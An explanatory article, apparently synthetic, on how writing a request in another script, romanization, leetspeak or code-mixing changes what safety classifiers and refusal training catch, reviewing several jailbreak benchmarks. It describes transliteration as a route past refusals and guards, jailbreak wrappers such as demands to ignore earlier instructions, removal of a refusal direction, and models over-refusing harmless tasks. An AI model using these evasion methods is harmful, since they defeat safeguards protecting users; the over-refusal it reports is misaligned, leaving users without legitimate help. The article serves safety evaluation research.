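# How script, spelling and punctuation change what AI safety classifiers catch

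## How safety classifiers read text, and the ways one sentence can be written

A safety classifier is a program that labels text harmful or harmless. Companies that run chatbots use classifiers alongside their language models, and they also train the models to decline some requests. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers usually build and test safety classifiers on text in a language's standard script. People write in many other ways. Hindi speakers type Hindi in Latin letters, Arabic speakers use digits for sounds that the Latin alphabet lacks, and Japanese bloggers swap a character for a Greek letter of similar shape. Each of these is a *written form*, meaning a way of writing a sentence that leaves its words unchanged. Classifiers often label two forms of the same sentence differently, letting some harmful text through and blocking some harmless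 text.

### Where systems judge text

The simplest device is a keyword filter, a list of words and phrases that a program compares with the text, blocking anything that contains a match. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services in force since November 2025, obliges providers to check what users type with keywords, classification models and other means. Its reference method calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which the provider updates at least once a week. Keyword filters match strings and have no access to meaning. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, an audit from *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026)

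 of the filters that developers use to clean training data, describes a blocklist of sexual vocabulary that removes any text containing one of its terms, whatever the context. A health leaflet can go out with the pornography.

A guard model is a separate classifier that labels a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe. It is usually a language model trained on labelled examples, so it can in principle take context into account. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard that checks both user prompts and model responses and has a third label, "controversial", for text whose safety depends on context or policy. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents a guard that checks only responses. It scores an answer while the assistant is still producing it and can stop the answer midway. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs classifiers on every user request to its Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2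 models, and a less capable model may answer most of the requests they block.

Guards also differ in what they count as unsafe. In the audit of training-data filters, three guard models each flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 of the 257,210 sentences that had passed every filter. More than two thirds of the flags from one of them, Llama Guard, were for intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters checks for.

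The assistant can also refuse a request itself. It learns to do this through refusal training, in which developers tune a model on examples until it refuses inappropriate or unsupported requests and still helps with the rest. Researchers compute a model's *refusal direction* by taking its average internal activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) on prompts it should refuse and subtracting the average on harmless prompts. Removing that direction suppresses refusal, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless prompts too. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, so a single direction captures only part of the mechanism.

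From outside the company, it can be hard to tell which layer acted. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), a study of a word game, reports an unusually clear case. Two of six providers, Z.ai and Moonshot, returned an error code instead of a reply to long prompts of ordinary encyclopedia text. This suggests a filter in front of the model, but the error doesn't show whether that filter was a keyword list or a classifier. Moonshot's filter was also inconsistent, passing one prompt twice and later rejecting it ten times in a row.

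### From a word to a label

The Hindi word for water is written पानी in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, and most people would type it as *pani* in Latin letters. A Hindi reader takes both for the same word, but a computer stores text as *code points*, the numbers that the Unicode standard gives to characters. The code points for पानी are U+092A, U+093E, U+0928 and U+0940 (the consonant p, a sign for long a, the consonant n and a sign for long i), and those for *pani* are U+0070, U+0061, U+006E and U+0069. The two spellings have no code points in common, so a keyword filter that lists only पानी will not catch *pani*.

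A guard model or an assistant goes on to cut the text into *tokens*, units that are often pieces of words. The program that does the cutting, the tokenizer, has a fixed vocabulary of character sequences that were frequent in a large sample of text. A common word may therefore survive whole while a rare one falls into fragments. Many tokenizers work on bytes, and the usual encoding, UTF-8, takes three bytes for each Devanagari character and one for each plain Latin letter, so पानी occupies twelve bytes and *pani* four. One tokenizer might keep पानी whole and split *pani* into *pa* and *ni*; another might do the reverse. Each token has an index number, under which the model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers. Layers of computation then combine the vectors of the whole prompt into a score, say a 3% probability that the text is unsafe, and a threshold turns the score into a label. (Some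 guards write out the label as a word instead, but the path up to that point is the same.)

So the classifier receives different input for the two forms, and nothing in that input marks them as the same word. If both get the same label for the right reason, the model has learned in training to treat them alike, for instance because they appeared in similar contexts. Jayakumar, Halder and Dabre (2026) cite earlier work in *Scripts Through Time*, a survey of script conversion in language technology, in which a linear boundary separated the tokens of different scripts almost perfectly. They interpret this as a sign that models struggle to learn a common space for all scripts. Later layers can still represent the two forms similarly, so the finding makes different labels plausible but doesn't show that they occur.

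Latin letters can also make it unclear which language a word belongs to. *Pani* is also the Polish word for "lady", so its language is clear only from the surrounding words.

### The kinds of variation

The examples below all use harmless words. In each row a reader who knows the conventions recovers the same message from both columns.

| Kind of variation | Usual form | Varied form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
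| Another script of the same language | вода (Serbian, Cyrillic) | voda (Serbian, Latin) | water |
| Romanization | पानी | pani | water |
| Code-mixing | mujhe pani chahiye | mujhe water chahiye | I need water |
| Substitution by sound | かわいい | かわE | cute |
| Substitution by shape | こんにちは | こωにちは | hello |
| Added or removed marks | مطر | مَطَر | rain |
| Punctuation, width, invisible characters | water | ｗａｔｅｒ | water |

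Serbian is commonly written in two scripts, both standard. Mandarin can likewise be written in Traditional or Simplified characters, and Punjabi in Gurmukhi or Shahmukhi.

Romanization means writing a language in Latin letters when it normally uses another script, and its rules range from strict to nonexistent. Pinyin is the standard Latin spelling of Mandarin pronunciation. ITRANS is a fixed mapping between Devanagari and plain keyboard characters, in which पानी becomes *pAnI*. Arabizi, informal Arabic in Latin letters and digits, has no fixed standard. Some romanizations also lose information. Jayakumar and colleagues single out Chinese, where the characters distinguish meanings that a phonetic spelling does not. For example, *shui* without tone marks can mean water, sleep or tax.

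Code-mixing, or using words from two or more languages in one sentence, fits the table badly because it strictly changes the wording, not how the words are written. Jayakumar and colleagues describe code-mixing and transliteration (converting text from one script to another) as independent phenomena that often occur together. Code-mixing is still relevant here because someone who types Hindi in Latin letters can add an English word without changing keyboards, and safety studies often test the two side by side.

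*User-Generated Text Corpus for Evaluating Japanese Morphological Analysis and Lexical Normalization* (Higashiyama, Utiyama and colleagues, 2021) presents a corpus of blog and question-and-answer sentences that includes two Japanese substitutions. One replaces the long *ii* at the end of *kawaii* with the letter E, whose English name sounds like it. The other replaces the character ん with the Greek ω, which looks roughly like it. English leetspeak also substitutes by shape, using digits for letters (*w4ter*).

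The Arabic row adds the small signs for short vowels, which everyday Arabic leaves out and formal writing can include, increasing the word from three code points to five. The last row uses full-width letters, designed to line up Latin text with East Asian characters. A writer can also separate letters with full stops or with a zero-width space, which has a code point but no visible shape. Unicode normalization, a set of rules that turns different code sequences for equivalent characters into one standard sequence, can convert the full-width letters to ordinary ones but leaves *pani* unchanged.

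These categories don't indicate motive. People can write the same string out of habit, because they lack the right keyboard, as a joke or to evade a filter, and the classifier receives only the string.

### Where written variation ends

Translation changes the words, so replacing *water* with *agua* doesn't count as another way to write the same sentence. This distinction is easy to lose because many test sets start from English. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), a safety benchmark in 18 languages, treats translation, code-switching (mixing languages) and transliteration as separate conditions. Its romanized Hindi prompts are English prompts translated into Hindi and then converted to Latin letters, so they differ from the English originals in both language and script. To measure the effect of script alone, one has to compare them with the same Hindi prompts in Devanagari.

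Dialect is a change of vocabulary, grammar or pronunciation. Higashiyama and colleagues classify every word both by the kind of vocabulary it belongs to and by the kind of spelling variant it is. They count the dialect word ほんま ("truly") as vocabulary and don't try to convert it to standard Japanese. Typing errors are a separate category of spelling variant. The boundary between dialect and spelling is less clear when people spell as they speak.

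Classical Chinese falls outside the definition because it is a change of style, even though it can look like an exotic way of writing. In modern Mandarin, "I drink water" is 我喝水. A classical version is 吾饮水, which uses the same script but different words for "I" and "drink". A classifier that fails on the classical sentence has trouble with old vocabulary and grammar, which better handling of scripts would not fix. The Pinyin version of the modern sentence, *wo he shui*, fits the definition because it keeps every word, though it shares no character with 我喝水.

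A cipher replaces characters by a rule that the reader has to know or work out. Moving each letter one place along the alphabet turns *water* into *xbufs*, which no English speaker reads at sight. Arabizi resembles a cipher only superficially. It can look like one to an outsider because it uses digits for some letters, such as 3 for ع and 7 for ح, as in *7abibi* ("my love"). *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) treats Arabizi as a writing system that arose when phones did not properly support Arabic script and that people kept using afterwards. Among the 189 Arabic speakers who answered the paper's survey, those who defended Arabizi mostly cited convenience, such as faster typing. The survey is good evidence that people write this way, but it went out through social media and research mailing lists, so it can't reliably show how many do.

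Arabizi also lacks the fixed rule that a cipher needs. The same word appears as *7abibi*, *7bbi*, *7abebe* and *7bibi*, and the spelling *matar* can mean "airport" or "rain". Keleg and colleagues cite a study that found 69 spellings of the Arabic phrase for "God willing" in Algerian comments. No conversion table can decode such text reliably, and a keyword list would need dozens of entries for one phrase. People read Arabizi by sound and context, though some respondents complained that only its users understand it or that spellings from other dialects are hard to read.

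ITRANS is closer to a cipher in form, since a program can convert it back mechanically, but its letters still follow the sounds of Hindi. *Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026), a study of requests in several written forms, uses ITRANS because it leaves no doubt about the correct conversion. This choice makes the requests less realistic, because a Hindi speaker in a chat is more likely to type *pani* than *pAnI*.

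### What studies count

Suppose a tester has 100 unsafe requests and 100 harmless ones, writes each in both native script and Latin letters, and gives every version to an assistant and a guard model. The counts in this example are invented.

| Measure | What it counts | Native script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | unsafe requests the assistant refuses | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
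| Attack success rate, broad count | unsafe requests the assistant does not refuse | 10 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Attack success rate, narrow count | unsafe requests that get usable harmful content | 6 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Unsafe-as-safe rate | unsafe prompts the guard labels safe | 20 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| False positive rate | harmless prompts the guard labels unsafe | 4 of 100 | 9 of 100 |

Changing the script causes a severe failure by the broad count but makes no difference by the narrow one. Only the broad count includes replies that neither refuse nor help, such as off-topic responses where the model mistook the request for something else.

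Published studies differ in what they count as a successful attack. Ifebi and colleagues count any response that an automatic judge does not classify as a refusal. They first discard incoherent output, but they check only language, valid characters and length, so a fluent answer to the wrong question would still count as a success. Bin Safi sorts responses into refusal, on topic, off topic and unusable, then judges separately whether the on-topic ones contain anything harmful. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) uses human raters and five categories, including "mixed or leaky" refusals and confused or irrelevant responses, and argues that evaluations should report what the response contained as well as whether the model refused. Studies that define success identically can still report rates that aren't comparable, since Bin Safi cites earlier work in which changing only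 the permitted response length moved attack success rates by up to 30 points.

The guard measures also have weaknesses, though less obvious ones. Kabir and colleagues define the unsafe-as-safe rate as the share of unsafe prompts that a guard predicts are safe. If the guard can also answer "controversial", the tester has to decide whether to count that label as safe or unsafe. A guard that flags every prompt gets a perfect rate of zero, so the figure means little without the false positive rate.

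The false positive rate depends on which harmless text the tester picked. Kabir and colleagues asked six language models to classify Bangla prompts, and the models wrongly flagged only 0.8% of the safe ones. But 576 of the 698 safe prompts were customer complaints made from product reviews, which are easy to recognise as harmless. Harmless questions about drugs or violence would be a harder test. Company figures can also use a different denominator. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that its safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests and trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure is a share of sessions and includes correct triggers, so it is not a false positive rate.

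The Chinese standard sets targets for both kinds of error. A service should refuse at least 95% of the questions in a must-refuse bank and at most 5% of those in a must-answer bank. The banks must cover every language the service supports, but the standard has no rule about different scripts or spellings within a language. A service could meet both targets in standard Chinese characters and do much worse on questions written in Pinyin.

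### Why the same item has to appear in every form

A paired design tests a classifier on the same items written in every form, so the topic, wording and correct label stay the same and only the script, spelling or punctuation changes. If a tester instead collects native-script prompts from news sites and romanized ones from chat groups, the classifier may do worse on the romanized set because the topics, slang or share of borderline cases differ.

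Kabir and colleagues used 10,245 Bangla prompts, each in Bangla script, in Latin letters and in a code-mixed version. They kept all versions of a prompt on the same side of the split between training and test data, so that their own classifier would not be tested on a prompt it had been trained on in another form.

Pairing also changes the statistics. McNemar's test uses only the items that flip, meaning those the classifier gets right in one form and wrong in the other, because the rest give no information about the effect of the writing. If *a* items go from correct to wrong when the script changes and *b* go from wrong to correct, the statistic is (|*a* − *b*| − 1)² / (*a* + *b*). With 60 flips one way and 20 the other, that gives 39² / 80, or about 19, far above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. With 40 flips each way, the classifier would be just as unstable, but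 there would be no sign that one script was worse. *Not Truly Multilingual* (2026) applies the test outside safety, to 375 items in three written forms of Punjabi. OpenAI's GPT-4o's results differed significantly between Gurmukhi and each of the other two forms, but not between Shahmukhi and Latin letters.

The design depends on accurate conversion, because if romanizing a prompt garbles it, the garbling looks like an effect of the script. Bin Safi had native speakers of Arabic and Hindi check the rewritten requests, whereas Kabir and colleagues generated theirs automatically and did not validate them by hand. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* reports that in a sample of 30 synthetic Arabizi prompts, 22 were natural or mostly natural, six were understandable but unnatural, and two were invalid or had changed meaning. The sample is too small to give a precise error rate. Bad conversions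 alone could explain a difference of a few points between scripts, but not one of 40 points.

Test pairs can also keep the writing similar and vary the harm. Ifebi and colleagues match each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless one of the same structure and length, so a system that refuses both has reacted to something other than the harm. *HaloGuard 2.0* does the same for responses, pairing one prompt with a safe and an unsafe completion. A guard that gives both completions the same label has probably judged the prompt and ignored the answer. Harmless examples matter when testing written variation because a guard can flag romanized text simply for being romanized. Its unsafe-as-safe rate would then be very low, and only harmless romanized prompts would reveal the fault.

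## Arabic, Hindi and Chinese requests written in Latin letters

Studies of romanized requests have had opposite results. In one benchmark, models that refused most harmful requests in Hindi or Korean script refused almost none after the requests were romanized. In another, romanization reduced the rate of successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its safety training should prevent) in all 12 languages tested. Most of this disagreement probably comes from differences in the tasks given to the models and in the definition of success.

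### Who writes this way

In many Indian chats, Latin letters are the normal way to write. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) cites a collection of WhatsApp messages from patients in which 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were romanized. *Script Gap* (2025) reports that 56% of messages to an Indian maternal-health service with 41 million patients were romanized. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) cites a 2014 study in which native Hindi speakers wrote 93.17% of their posts in Latin script and 2.93% in Devanagari. But that study looked at social media content that mixes Hindi with English, where Latin letters are likely to be more common.

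Arabic speakers are more divided. Of the 189 people who answered the survey by Keleg and colleagues, 144 came from Algeria, Egypt, Lebanon, Morocco and Tunisia. In Egypt (22 of 33) and Algeria (13 of 21), most respondents thought Arabizi was useful only in limited contexts. In the other three countries, respondents were split between that view and preferring Arabizi to Arabic script. Ten Egyptians had stopped using Arabizi, compared with at most one person in each of the other four countries. In all five countries, more people said their use of Arabizi had fallen since they started texting than said it had risen.

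Ninety-one respondents explained their views in their own words. Thirteen said that typing in Arabizi is faster, and 11 that it saves them from changing keyboards when they mix languages. Eight pointed out that some people, such as Arabs raised abroad, can't read Arabic script. But 15 worried about losing their cultural identity or proficiency in Arabic. Tunisians and Moroccans were the most likely to reply in Arabizi, whichever script the other person had used. The survey covered texting and social media, so it doesn't show how often people write to chatbots this way.

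Mandarin speakers commonly type Pinyin, but usually to enter characters. For example, they type *shui* and pick 水 from a list. A message written entirely in Pinyin is therefore a less natural test than one written entirely in romanized Hindi.

### How regular the spelling is

Arabizi has no standard spelling, but people often spell a word the same way. Keleg and colleagues asked respondents to write 210 Arabic words in Latin letters. Each Egyptian word drew about 25 answers but only about five different spellings, and one spelling was clearly the most common in most of the paper's printed examples. The most common spelling differs between countries. For رقيق ("thin"), 14 of 21 Moroccan answers were *r9i9* and 8 of 14 Lebanese answers were *r2i2*. The digit 8 can stand for غ (roughly a French *r*) in Egypt, Lebanon and Tunisia, but for ه (an *h*) in Algeria and Morocco. A moderation system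 that works on Egyptian Arabizi could therefore misread Moroccan text, and Keleg and colleagues recommend testing such systems on several dialects.

Buckwalter transliteration, a scheme for Arabic, is reversible like ITRANS and pairs each Arabic character with one Latin character. Pinyin also has fixed rules, but a program can't reliably turn it back into Chinese characters when the tone marks are missing.

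Because of these differences, poor test results can have different causes. A model can learn Arabizi only from examples, so poor results may mean that its training data contained little of it. Poor results on ITRANS are less likely to come from ambiguous spelling, though a model may still have seen few texts in that scheme. Results on toneless Pinyin reflect both the change of script and a loss of information.

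### Refusals disappear when models answer freely

*Minionese*, the benchmark by Ifebi and colleagues, takes its 385 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a widely used English collection. A language model wrote their harmless partners, and Google Translate put both into 18 languages. These range from Chinese and German, with plenty of training data, to Yoruba and Guaraní, with very little. Every prompt then appears in four versions, for a total of 55,440:

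- a standard translation of the whole prompt
- "translationese", produced by translating the prompt, translating it back into English and then translating it again
- a code-switched version, in which only the words that separate the harmful prompt from its harmless partner are in the other language and the rest stays in English
- a transliterated version, in which the full translation is converted to another script

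The benchmark tested three open models of seven or eight billion parameters: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Cohere's Aya-Expanse-8B. A classifier called WildGuard judged the responses, after translation into English where necessary. Any response it did not label a refusal counted as a successful attack.

By this count, romanization removed nearly all refusals in several languages. The attack success rate for Hindi on Llama was 15% in Devanagari and 99% in Latin letters. For Korean on Aya, it rose from 14% to 98%. Romanized requests also succeeded 99% of the time in Korean and 97% in Chinese on Llama, and 84% in Arabic on Aya. According to the paper, transliteration was the most effective of the four rewritings for Chinese, Arabic, Russian, Korean and Japanese as a group, though the paper's discussion gives no separate figure for Japanese.

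Bad conversions alone are unlikely to explain a rise of 84 points. But the rates include every lost refusal, whether or not the resulting answer was harmful. Bin Safi, who also used AdvBench prompts, found that most lost refusals turned into off-topic text.

Ifebi and colleagues explain the loss by treating refusal as a threshold decision inside the model. If *h* is the vector of activations once the model has read the prompt and *r* is the refusal direction, the model refuses when the product *r · h* exceeds some value *τ*. A harmful request can miss the threshold in two ways. The model may represent the request as harmful, but in a part of its activation space that has little overlap with *r*. They think this is the usual cause when requests are translated into languages such as Hindi and Swahili. Or the representation of harm may break down, so that the refusal mechanism has nothing to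 respond to. They think this happens with romanized text, and call it a failure of "semantic recovery".

The evidence for the second explanation is thin. To see whether the models represented harm, the team trained simple classifiers on the models' activations and measured how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lay. They used the standard translations, so they didn't measure what happens with romanized prompts. They also acknowledge that the link they found between activations and behaviour is a correlation, which nobody has yet tested by intervening in the models.

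The explanation is also hard to reconcile with how the benchmark counts successes. A model that fails to recover the meaning of a romanized request can't give useful help with it. For the 99% to represent real danger, the model would have to keep the content of the request and lose only the signal that it is harmful. That is possible, but the benchmark doesn't separate such cases from those where the meaning is lost too.

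The results were very different for languages that already use Latin letters, with a success rate of 0% after transliteration for French, Scottish Gaelic and Yoruba. The paper concludes that script determines how vulnerable a language is to this rewriting, but these figures are weak evidence for that. The French prompts were converted into Cyrillic, so they don't test romanization. Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic are already written in Latin letters, so romanizing them should change little beyond accents. Yet the success rate for Yoruba on Qwen fell from 75% in the standard translation to 0%. Such a large drop on nearly identical text suggests a fault in the conversion or the scoring.

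Russian is an exception in the other direction. It is normally written in Cyrillic, so it should behave like Hindi and Korean, but on Qwen the rate for romanized Russian was 48 points below the English baseline. That figure is inconsistent with the one for Yoruba. A rate can be 48 points below the baseline only if the baseline is at least 48%, but Yoruba's rate of 0% is reported as 38 points below the same baseline, which would put the baseline at 38%. The large increases for Hindi, Korean, Chinese and Arabic don't depend on these numbers, but the near-zero rates are too doubtful to support a general rule about script.

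### The opposite result under a fixed answer format

*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested 12 models on 45,216 prompts in 12 South Asian languages. Most prompts require an answer in JSON, a structured data format, with a decision (REFUSE, COMPLY or ABSTAIN) and a short justification. A program reads the decision, so no other model has to judge the response. A smaller set of 2,580 prompts lets the models answer freely.

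The romanization result comes from harmless prompts, each of which wraps a Wikipedia passage in the kind of instruction jailbreaks use, such as a demand to ignore earlier instructions, play a role or answer in a particular format. One example puts a short Odia text about doors after an order to reply in YAML, a data format. If the model answers COMPLY, the benchmark records a successful jailbreak, even though nothing harmful has happened, because it is meant to measure how easily these instructions sway the model.

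An automatic transliteration tool produced a Latin-letter version of these prompts and a mixed version with lines in both scripts. The table gives the success rates, averaged over the 12 models.

| Language | Native script | Latin letters | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 76.7% | 41.0% | 56.6% |
| Gujarati | 76.1% | 40.6% | 38.9% |
| Hindi | 75.0% | 39.4% | 50.5% |
| Kannada | 79.9% | 40.2% | 50.1% |
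| Malayalam | 71.7% | 46.0% | 57.1% |
| Marathi | 70.0% | 40.6% | 47.5% |
| Nepali | 74.3% | 39.9% | 41.0% |
| Odia | 79.6% | 41.8% | 46.7% |
| Punjabi | 75.6% | 39.5% | 48.6% |
| Tamil | 67.9% | 44.8% | 57.5% |
| Telugu | 66.9% | 37.2% | 42.7% |
| Urdu | 80.0% | 36.9% | 36.4% |

Romanization lowered the rate in every language, by 34 points on average, and mixing scripts lowered it by 27. The paper's text doesn't always match its table, though the differences don't change the overall direction. The text gives a range of 10 to 37 points for the mixed-script drops, which leaves out Urdu's drop of 43.6. A few lines later it gives about 43 points for Urdu in both forms, which matches the table. It also names Urdu and Odia as the languages that romanization affected most, but Kannada's drop (39.7 points) was larger than Odia's (37.8).

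The effect varied greatly between models. Scores fell by 63.6 points for Google's Gemma 2 9B and 59.1 for Cohere's Command A, but only 9.2 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. They barely changed for Qwen 1.5 and for Sarvam 1, which an Indian company built for Indian languages.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri attribute the drop to tokenization breaking romanized words into awkward fragments, but their own correlations give this little support. The number of tokens per character correlates with the change in success rate at only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. The share of Latin letters has a stronger correlation, 0.31, but it is positive, which by the paper's definitions means that prompts with more Latin letters tended to show smaller drops.

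A lower rate is also hard to interpret because the prompts are harmless. A model that stops answering COMPLY has refused or abstained on a task it could safely have done. The JSON format itself makes this more likely. GPT-4o refused 65% of plain harmless tasks when it had to answer in JSON and none when it could answer freely. With free answers, nearly every wrapped task counted as a successful jailbreak because the models did what was asked.

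The scoring also makes it unclear what the drop under romanization consists of. Malformed JSON counts as ABSTAIN, which should lower the success rate. Yet Sarvam 1 produced valid JSON for only 18.6% of the wrapped prompts and still has a success rate of 95.9%. Both figures can be right only if the success rate excludes many of the abstentions. The drop could therefore be refusals alone or a mix of refusals, abstentions and broken output, and the tables don't break these down by script.

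The paper mentions one harmful request, in Odia, that several models answered in native script but often refused in Latin letters. This shows that romanization can make a model more cautious about real harm, but a single example without counts doesn't establish how often that happens.

### Romanized requests and web lookups

In a third test, from *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), models received a harmful request and the address of a web page that would help with it. They first had to decide whether to fetch the page or respond without it. The study calls a fetch "admission" because it lets the request into the next stage, where the model reads the page and can still refuse.

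Most of the study compares languages, but one control experiment changes only the script. It converts the Hindi requests to ITRANS and the Chinese ones to Pinyin and gives them to four commercial models. The table shows the share of 296 harmful requests for which each model fetched the page.

| Model | Hindi, Devanagari | Hindi, ITRANS | Chinese characters | Pinyin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.7% | 67.2% | 23.6% | 81.0% |
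| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.9% | 47.0% | 43.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.1% | 76.3% | 44.1% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.9% | 88.5% | 64.2% | 91.5% |
| Average | 43.4% | 69.7% | 43.9% | 74.4% |

All four models fetched more pages for romanized requests in both languages. The average for the same requests in English was 39.1%, close to the averages for Hindi and Chinese in their usual scripts but not to those for the romanized versions. This is evidence that the effect extends beyond small open models, although Gemini's increase of about seven points is modest.

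When these models fetched a page for a harmful request in Chinese characters or Devanagari, they gave a harmful answer about two thirds of the time. Nawal and colleagues give no such figure for the romanized requests, and they didn't romanize their harmless requests. In the usual scripts, the models fetched the page for about 95% of harmless requests, roughly 50 percentage points more often than for harmful ones. If that 95% held in Latin letters, romanization would have cut the gap by about half, making the models substantially worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But the models may also have fetched pages for romanized requests because they were unsure what the user wanted. The team found that the models identified the user's goal at least 97% of the time in Devanagari and Chinese characters, but didn't run this check for ITRANS or Pinyin.

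### Why the results disagree

Hindi appears in all three studies, which makes the conflict easy to see.

| | Ifebi and colleagues | Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | Nawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the prompt | harmful request | harmless task in a jailbreak wrapper | harmful request with a web address |
| Form of the answer | free text | JSON with a decision | page fetch or direct reply |
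| What counts | anything but a refusal | COMPLY | a page fetch |
| Hindi, native script | 15% (Llama) | 75.0% (12 models) | 43.4% (four models) |
| Hindi, Latin letters | 99% (Llama) | 39.4% (12 models) | 69.7% (four models) |

Language can't explain why the Hindi rate rises in two studies and falls in the other. Model choice probably doesn't explain it either, since it seems to affect the size of the change more than its direction. The three romanization tests have no model in common, so no model can be compared across them directly. But the 12 models in *IndicJR* range from seven billion to 405 billion parameters and include commercial systems, and none of their average rates rose with romanization. In the tool-use study, the rates rose for all four models.

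Task and scoring are better candidates, because they treat a confused model in opposite ways. Suppose a model complies with 10 of 100 harmful requests in native script and refuses the other 90. When the same requests are in Latin letters, it misreads 60 of them and writes fluent, irrelevant replies. It refuses 36 of the 40 it understands and complies with the other 4. The rule in *Minionese* counts the irrelevant replies as successful attacks, so the model's attack success rate rises from 10% to 64%, though it is no more willing to help with harmful requests.

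Suppose the same model receives 100 harmless wrapped tasks in JSON and complies with 75 of them in native script. In Latin letters it again misreads 60, but this time it refuses or abstains when it can't tell what the task is. If it complies with 30 of the 40 it understands, its success rate falls from 75% to 30% because of the same confusion that produced the earlier result.

Some evidence suggests that real models behave like this. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found refusals of harmless tasks in which the model wrongly claimed that the user had supplied no usable text, but they don't say how many of those prompts were romanized. *Script Gap* found that romanization also hurts performance when nobody is trying to evade anything. Models that sorted patients' messages by medical urgency did 8.6% worse on romanized messages. Their written reasoning often captured the symptoms, but they didn't reliably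 assign the right category, so "confusion" here may include understanding a message but not acting on it.

Confusion explains the tool-use result less well. Opening a page could be a sensible response to an unclear request, which would make the increase mostly harmless. The model could also understand the request but fail to recognise that it should decline, which would make the increase a safety failure.

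The method of romanization could also matter, because models may handle some spellings better than others. ITRANS looks odd to most Hindi speakers, while the tool behind *IndicJR* aims at more ordinary spellings. None of the three studies used messages that people had typed in Latin letters themselves. This probably affects the size of the changes, but it is hard to see how it could turn a rise of 84 points into a fall of 36.

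A direct test would give the same models the same harmful requests in both scripts, once with free-form answers and once with JSON answers, and record separately whether each response refuses, helps or fails to address the request. *IndicJR* already contains 1,800 plain harmful requests in the JSON format, but reports no comparison of scripts for them. Part of the problem is simpler with guard models, because the kind that BanglaShield tests returns a label and so cannot go off topic.

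## Whether the model fails to understand the request or fails to refuse it

When refusals disappear after a change of script, the right repair depends on whether the model understood the request.

### Three explanations

One explanation is that a model may be able to read a script in which it never learned to refuse. Developers do most safety training on standard text, while a model's general abilities come from much broader data.

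Another is that the model can't read the rewritten text, so it can neither refuse the request for its content nor help with it.

Bin Safi proposes a third possibility, that the model can recover the request's meaning when a prompt tells it to but doesn't do so when it simply answers.

| Explanation | Tests of understanding | Reply to a harmful request | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal depends on the script | pass | harmful answer | safety training in more scripts |
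| The model can't read the text | fail | irrelevant or garbled text | teach the model to read the script |
| The model doesn't use a meaning it can recover | pass | irrelevant text | make the model decode the text first |

These explanations don't exclude each other. Different models can fail for different reasons, and so can one model on different requests.

### Testing understanding without asking for an answer

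Bin Safi put 200 AdvBench requests into six written forms: Arabic script and Arabizi, Devanagari and ITRANS, and standard English and leetspeak. Ten open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, answered every version, giving 12,000 responses. The test includes the leetspeak pair because both versions are in English, so poor coverage of the language can't explain a failure.

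All ten models refused less often in all three rewritten forms. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, refused 91% of the requests in Arabic script and about 12% in Arabizi.

Refusals are a poor measure of understanding, though, because a model can refuse text that it can't read. The smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, refused 56% of the Arabizi requests and 59% of the ITRANS ones, and only the 27-billion-parameter model refused more. Yet when Gemma-3-1B had to convert ITRANS to Devanagari, only 22.5% of its attempts were at least half right. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* similarly found that Llama-3-8B refused 49.6% of harmless prompts in Arabizi.

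Bin Safi therefore used two tests in which the model never responds to the request. In one, the model rewrites the text in its usual script, and a program compares the result with the correct version character by character. Five of six models passed on at least 97% of ITRANS requests, but a similarity of only 0.5 out of 1 counted as a pass. Bin Safi acknowledges that a model could also convert the letters without understanding the text.

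The other test is multiple choice, with a rewritten request and four possible meanings. A harmless equivalent would be *kif a3mal shai* ("how do I make tea"), with options about making tea, making coffee, selling tea and storing tea. The wrong options are the requests that share the most words with the right one, so recognising a single word is rarely enough. The test uses only the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D as its next token, so the model writes nothing and can't refuse.

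Small models often favour certain answer letters regardless of the question. Gemma-3-1B picked B in only 2 of 180 trial items, although the correct answers were evenly spread. To correct for this, the test shows each of 50 requests four times, with the right answer in a different position each time. A model that always picks A then scores 25%, the same as guessing.

The models also had to pass a format check, in which the right option was an exact copy of the text above it. Six of the 18 combinations of model and written form failed, leaving 12 from five models. In ten of those 12, the models ranked the right meaning first more than 76% of the time. Qwen3-4B scored 78.5% on Arabizi, yet it refused only 5% of the 200 Arabizi requests, compared with 94% in Arabic script.

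Romanized text sounds like the original, so a model might match sounds without understanding the meaning. A stricter version of the test gives the options in English. In the table, "engaged" means that the model either answered or refused the same 50 requests. The adjusted score corrects for lucky guesses with the usual formula, (score − 25) / 75, which assumes that a model either can identify the answer or picks evenly among the options. Bin Safi reports only the raw scores.

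| Model | Arabizi: raw score | Adjusted | Engaged | ITRANS: raw score | Adjusted | Engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 56.0% | 41% | 32% | 61.5% | 49% | 44% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.5% | 42% | 4% | 68.5% | 58% | 16% |
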